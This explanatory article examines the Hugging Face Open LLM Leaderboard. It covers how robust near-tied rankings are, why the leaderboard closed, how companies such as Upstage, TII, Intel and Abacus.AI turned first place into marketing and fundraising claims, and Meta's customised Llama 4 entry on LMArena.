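In a smaller experiment, researchers only shuffled the answers, and five of the 11 models changed rank. Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and fell from third to ninth, while the chat version of Llama-2-13B rose from ninth to fifth. The experiment covered only three subjects and roughly 300 questions, so some of the smaller moves could be chance.

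Yi-34B and Llama-2-70B stayed first and second, but the gap between them shrank from 8.0 points to 4.7. The leaderboard averaged six tests, so a 3.3-point change on one of them would move a model's average by 0.55 points, slightly less than SOLAR's 0.60-point lead over Qwen-72B.

Later research also suggests caution about narrow leads. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) used the leaderboard's BBH results for 4,507 models and found that the risk of manipulation was concentrated among already competitive models. Ranking by mean win rate, which depends on how often a model beats the others, was the hardest method to manipulate in every size group.

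Three other papers from 2026 looked at model rankings more generally:

- *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined the "winner's curse": the model with the highest of many noisy scores has probably been lucky as well as good. Correcting for this changed the winner's score by more than one point on 7 of 14 benchmarks. On 12 of them, several models shared the top tier.
- *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) compared rankings on different selections of questions. The overall order was stable, but on four of five benchmarks, models within one point of each other swapped places unusually often.
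- *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) found that, across 12 models, an equally reasonable test set-up could turn 85% of the answers marked correct into wrong ones.

By these standards, SOLAR's lead over Qwen-72B was nearly a tie. Qwen2-72B-Instruct's lead of more than six points in June 2024 is much harder to attribute to luck or formatting.

Even when a model leads by a wide margin, it can be unclear what the tests measured. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's BBH scores with a method psychologists use to infer mental abilities from test results. The main "ability" the analysis found appeared to be largely a proxy for the number of parameters.

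### The end of the leaderboard

Hugging Face closed the leaderboard on 13 March 2025, by which time version 2 had ranked 4,576 models, according to Kearns. The maintainers said they closed it because its tests didn't measure reasoning or the ability to act as an agent, both of which had become important. Acting as an agent means carrying out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. The point about agents is hard to dispute, since all six benchmarks consisted of self-contained questions or instructions.

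The next day burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement in a post on Hugging Face's site and recommended more specialised leaderboards that other groups maintained, including Chatbot Arena for general use and GAIA for agents. In burtenshaw's view, sharing the work was more sustainable than having one company evaluate every model.

One user replied that the alternatives mostly listed the big providers' models, which left independent developers with nowhere to compare their own. The user would have preferred Hugging Face to keep the leaderboard and replace its tests every few months.

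## How companies used first place in announcements, sales and fundraising

First place meant that a model had the highest average score on four or six tests. Companies used this to claim that they had the best open model in the world, to sell products and to attract investors. The best evidence that the rank helped comes from Upstage, because one of its main investors cited the rank when announcing its investment. But that investor also gave other reasons and might have invested anyway.

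### From the highest average to the best in the world

TII, a state institute, used its May 2023 announcement about Falcon-40B partly to promote the UAE. It wrote that it had secured the country "a seat at the table" in generative AI, and called Hugging Face the world's "definitive independent verifier" of AI models. Hugging Face was independent in that it ran the tests itself, but its ranking was not definitive, because it soon corrected its MMLU scoring and LLaMA-65B came out ahead. TII also claimed that the ranking confirmed Falcon's "prowess in making AI more transparent, inclusive, and accessible", but the four tests measured none of these qualities. The UAE had a better argument in having trained a competitive base model at all, which did not depend on ranking first.

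In September 2023, TII announced Falcon-180B as the "World's Most Powerful Open LLM" and said it ranked first on the leaderboard for "Open Access LLMs". TII specified only later in the announcement that the model led among pretrained models, a category that excluded fine-tuned competitors.

In its July 2023 release, Upstage claimed to have the world's most advanced open-source generative AI model, even though the same release put its score just behind Llama 2 70B's.

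The release also promoted "private AI", meaning models that a company adapts to its own data. Upstage warned that ChatGPT could leak confidential information, and noted that Apple, Amazon and other large companies had banned their staff from using it. Upstage presented its own model as an alternative with fewer security risks and fewer hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).

The leaderboard offered little support for this. None of its benchmarks tested security, and a company can keep its data in-house with any open-weight model it runs on its own machines. For hallucinations, Upstage cited a score of 56.5 against 52.8 for Meta, apparently on TruthfulQA. That test measures whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, not whether it invents figures when summarising a sales report.

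When SOLAR came first in December, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Upstage Unveils Pre-trained LLM 'Sola'... Joins Global Competition* that it far surpassed Alibaba's Qwen at less than a sixth of the size. The size comparison was right, but SOLAR led by only 0.60 points. The newspaper also called the top-ranked model pretrained, but the score of 74.2 belonged to the fine-tuned version, and the base model scored well below Qwen-72B. Upstage's chief executive, Sung Kim, called SOLAR "a model that surpasses global AI companies".

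Abacus.AI's chief executive, Bindu Reddy, made the strongest claim, posting that Smaug-72B was the first model with an average of 80 and adding, "In other words, it is the world's best open-source foundation model." A foundation model is usually a base model that others can build on, whereas Smaug was a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's. The average also did not measure conversation, where Smaug scored below miqu.

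VentureBeat repeated the claim in *Meet Smaug-72B the new king of open source AI*, which opened by reporting that Smaug was the best open-source model in the world according to Hugging Face's rankings. The article also quoted Reddy crediting Abacus.AI's techniques for the high GSM8K score, and repeated that they had made the model especially good at mathematics. Nearly all of the improvement over Qwen-72B on that test was Moreh's work. The article compared Smaug with Qwen-72B but never mentioned Moreh's model, so readers could not have learned this from it. It did note that Smaug still scored below human level and might not stay first for long.

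### Selling products with a rank

Upstage also used SOLAR's rank to sell the model through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In a March 2024 release, Amazon (2024) announced that AWS customers could use the 10.7-billion-parameter model, sold as SOLAR Mini, and cited its first place and score of 74.2. Amazon presented the result as proof that SOLAR matched or outperformed larger models, which would save customers money on graphics chips.

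A smaller model is cheaper to run regardless of its leaderboard rank, but whether it performs as well as a larger one depends on the task. On MMLU, SOLAR scored 11 points lower than Qwen-72B. Amazon also offered SOLAR for use in Korean, although all six leaderboard benchmarks were in English.

The rank was also out of date by then, because Smaug had overtaken SOLAR by more than six points in February. Upstage still claimed, in the company description at the end of the release, that Solar had "consistently dominated" the leaderboard.

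The release named four companies already using the model, including the question-and-answer site Quora. It quoted two of them, and neither mentioned the rank. ConnectWave, which runs price comparison sites, praised how well the model worked with the company's data on 1.4 billion products. The education company Qanda talked about its partnership with Upstage. The quotations were chosen for a press release, so the rank may still have first drawn the companies' attention.

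In December 2024 Upstage made a narrower claim for its next model, the 22-billion-parameter Solar Pro. According to Amazon (2024), the preview version had topped the leaderboard in September among models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. The release stated this size limit in the same sentence as the rank, which made it more careful than the earlier claims. It also listed good results on two other leaderboards, so Upstage no longer relied on Hugging Face's alone.

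Intel used a leaderboard rank to promote its Gaudi 2 processors, which compete with Nvidia's chips. In October 2023 it fine-tuned Mistral 7B on eight of them, and on 30 November it announced that the model had achieved "Top Ranking on LLM Leaderboard!" Elsewhere Intel specified that one of its models had ranked first among those with 7 billion parameters. In the model card for *neural-chat-7b-v3-1*, Intel named the processor in the first sentence and referred readers to the leaderboard to see how the model was doing. Intel wrote that it had chosen the leaderboard's tests because they had become "the standard for LLM performance".

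The model's average was 59.06, compared with 50.32 for Mistral 7B. More than five of those nearly nine points came from DROP, the faulty reading test that Hugging Face removed at about the time of Intel's announcement. On the six remaining tests Intel's model led by only 4.0 points:

(369.57 − 345.69) / 6 = 3.98

The scores were weak evidence for the chip because they showed only that a developer could fine-tune a competitive small model on Gaudi 2, not that doing so was faster or cheaper than on other hardware. Intel's instructions included steps for running the same training script on an Nvidia chip.

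### Upstage's investors

On 11 January 2024, four weeks after Upstage announced SOLAR's first place, the South Korean trading and investment company SK Networks signed a deal to invest 25 billion won ($19 million) in Upstage. This made it the lead investor in Upstage's Series B, the company's second main funding round. According to Jo (2024) in *SK Networks invests W25b in Upstage*, SK Networks cited SOLAR's rank and its score of 74.2. The investor evidently thought the rank would help justify the deal in public.

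SK Networks gave three reasons for investing in Upstage, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Networks Invests 25 Billion KRW in AI Solution Startup* (2024): the startup's technology, the growth of the AI industry, and the prospect of working with SK Networks' own businesses, especially a data management company it had recently acquired. The leaderboard rank is relevant only to the first reason, and Upstage also had other technical credentials, including ten gold medals in Kaggle's data science competitions.

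The full round came to about 100 billion won ($72 million) in April, with the state-owned Korea Development Bank among the new investors. Upstage's sales had also grown by then, with about 10 billion won of orders in the first quarter, twice as much as in all of 2023, according to KED Global's *Korea's AI startup Upstage raises $72 mn for global expansion* (2024). It was negotiating deals worth another 30 billion won.

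The timing doesn't prove that first place brought Upstage customers, or that those customers led to the investment. Four weeks is a short time to arrange an investment of this size, so the talks with SK Networks probably began before SOLAR reached first place. Upstage's earlier ranks, in the summer of 2023, could still have played a part. The new orders covered both Solar and Document AI, Upstage's software for reading documents, which was never on the leaderboard. KED Global gave no separate figures for the two products, so the rank's effect on Solar's sales can't be isolated, even if it was large. Demand for AI was also growing quickly, and Upstage's sales might have risen without a first-place ranking.

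The rank probably helped Upstage get noticed and helped SK Networks defend the investment. There is no good evidence of how much money it brought in or whether any investor would have stayed away without it.

Upstage kept raising money long after SOLAR had lost first place. In August 2025 the Korea Development Bank led a bridge round, a smaller round between two main ones. Wowtale reported that Amazon and the chipmaker AMD joined as new investors, and that Upstage had been chosen to lead a group in the government's programme to develop Korean AI models. Upstage now said that investors were backing it because they saw its technology as a strategic asset for the country. Amazon's (2025) announcement of the investment didn't mention the leaderboard, which had closed five months before the round.

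SK Networks invested in Upstage again in February 2026, using an option it had negotiated in 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Networks Makes Additional 47 Billion Won Investment in AI Specialist Upstage* still cited SOLAR's first place at the end of 2023 as a sign of Upstage's ability. Jang (2026) reports in *앤트로픽에 돈 몰리는데…IPO 앞둔 업스테이지, 자금 확보 '고심'* that Upstage raised its Series C in April and sought more money in September ahead of a stock market listing.

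| Date | Investment in Upstage | Won | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Series A | 31.6 billion | Wowtale |
| April 2024 | Series B, including 25 billion from SK Networks | About 100 billion | KED Global |
| August 2025 | Bridge round | 62 billion | Wowtale |
| February 2026 | Further investment by SK Networks | 47 billion | The Asia Business Daily |
| April 2026 | Series C | About 180 billion | Jang |
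| September 2026 | Round before the listing, amount sought | 200 billion | Jang |

On 9 November 2026 Upstage announced that Nvidia would join a second Series C round (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *업스테이지, 아마존·AMD 이어 엔비디아 투자 받는다*). Jang put the company's value at around 2 trillion won and wrote that it was leaning towards listing on KOSDAQ, South Korea's market for smaller and technology companies, though Upstage had not settled on a market or a date. A controversy over a former presidential secretary's shareholding had also complicated the listing plans and raised questions about the valuation (Jun, 2026, *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy*).

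### 01.AI and Abacus.AI

The Chinese startup 01.AI looks like an even clearer case of a rank bringing in money. South China Morning Post's *China start-up 01.AI hits US$1 billion valuation* carried a Bloomberg report that the company had passed a $1 billion valuation "on the strength of" its new model, Yi-34B. Hugging Face had ranked the model first among pretrained models the weekend before.

First place gave 01.AI a striking headline for its funding news, but the order of events makes it very unlikely that the rank produced the company's valuation. 01.AI uploaded Yi-34B on 2 November 2023 and led the leaderboard by 5 November. On 6 November it officially released the model, having already completed a funding round led by Alibaba's cloud business, according to Yicai Global's *Kaifu Lee's 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says*. Investors could hardly have negotiated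 the whole round in four days. They may have seen the model's test results privately, and they were also backing a well-known founder, Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures.

Abacus.AI made the boldest claim but does not appear to have raised money soon afterward. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists a $50 million round in October 2021 on its *Abacus.AI IPO* page and no other until December 2025, 22 months after Smaug's release. The company then raised $55.5 million at a valuation of $610 million. It may not have sought funding between the two rounds, and by the second it was marketing an AI assistant for professionals.

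### The dispute over useless models

Some critics thought the leaderboard did harm by giving developers the wrong target. Patel and Nishball (2023) argued this in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, published that August by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. They wrote that teams with little computing power were wasting it on fine-tuning small models with the output of larger ones to score well on benchmarks that rewarded style over accuracy. In their view, Hugging Face was tricking open-source developers into making models that were "useless for real usage".

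Nathan Lambert, who had worked on the leaderboard in its early days and acknowledged this bias, replied in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*. Lambert mainly argued that the leaderboard helped people find models. Hugging Face hosted so many that a good one from an unknown developer could get almost no downloads, and small startups couldn't easily pay for all the testing themselves. Companies looking for a model to fine-tune would mostly compare base models, so the many dubious fine-tuned ones mattered less to them. Users also watched for suspicious results, and some plotted MMLU scores against model size to find outliers.

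Lambert blamed the exaggerated claims on companies' messaging and used Falcon-180B as the example. Its developers had told Lambert that the model was trained on little code or mathematics and was not well suited to the leaderboard's tests. Lambert found it very good at chat, which the leaderboard didn't measure. In its announcement, TII left out most of this and focused on the model's first-place ranking.

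Patel had also complained, in an interview Lambert quoted, that people were training on the answers to TruthfulQA and then announcing that they had matched GPT-4. Patel wanted Hugging Face to use much better tests or take the leaderboard down. Later events supported this criticism, as Hugging Face found signs of contamination on TruthfulQA and replaced all the benchmarks in 2024. The criticism about style was weaker, at least for this leaderboard, because most of its tests compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so a model gained little by writing well.

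Lambert's point about discovery also holds, at least for Upstage. By April 2024, developers had made about 1,000 fine-tuned models from Solar, according to KED Global. But Hugging Face found that some models near the top of the leaderboard had very few users.

Lambert was right that nobody forced companies to turn a small lead into a claim to be the best in the world. But ranking models by a single average made that claim easy, and Hugging Face could have made it harder by showing near-ties as ties.

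### Rankings in newer announcements

Chatbot Arena, which burtenshaw had recommended as a replacement for general use, was called LMArena in 2025. Users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the one they prefer. Models gain or lose rating points depending on the votes.

Within weeks of the Open LLM Leaderboard's closure, Meta made a misleading announcement about an LMArena score. When it released Llama 4 Maverick in April, it advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (quoted in Simon Willison's *Llama 4*), which placed second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That version was not the model people could download. Willison, a developer, first reported the rank as Maverick's, then added a correction in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* after realising the mistake.

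LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also tightened its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with plenty of emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The version that Meta had actually released came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a post quoted in Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

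In Meta's defence, the entry's name included the word "Experimental", and LMArena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. Meta could not have made this switch on the Open LLM Leaderboard, because Hugging Face tested only parameters that anyone could download. Patel and Nishball's complaint about style also fits LMArena much better than the leaderboard they were criticising.

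Some companies that once advertised first place now emphasise practical work. Abacus.AI still uses the Smaug name, but *Open-Source Generative AI*, a page on its site, presents the current models as reliable agents for businesses. When Upstage launched Solar Open 2, an open-weight model with 250 billion parameters, in July 2026, Sung Kim told the audience that trying the model at work would convince them more than its benchmark scores (Ahn, 2026, *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개*).

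Upstage still published scores, including 92.4 on the coding test LiveCodeBench and 83.1 on K-Domain, a test of Korean that is closer to what Upstage's Korean customers need than the English tests of 2023. But Upstage reported these results itself, on tests it had chosen to highlight, and Hugging Face had started the leaderboard because it couldn't reproduce self-reported scores like these.
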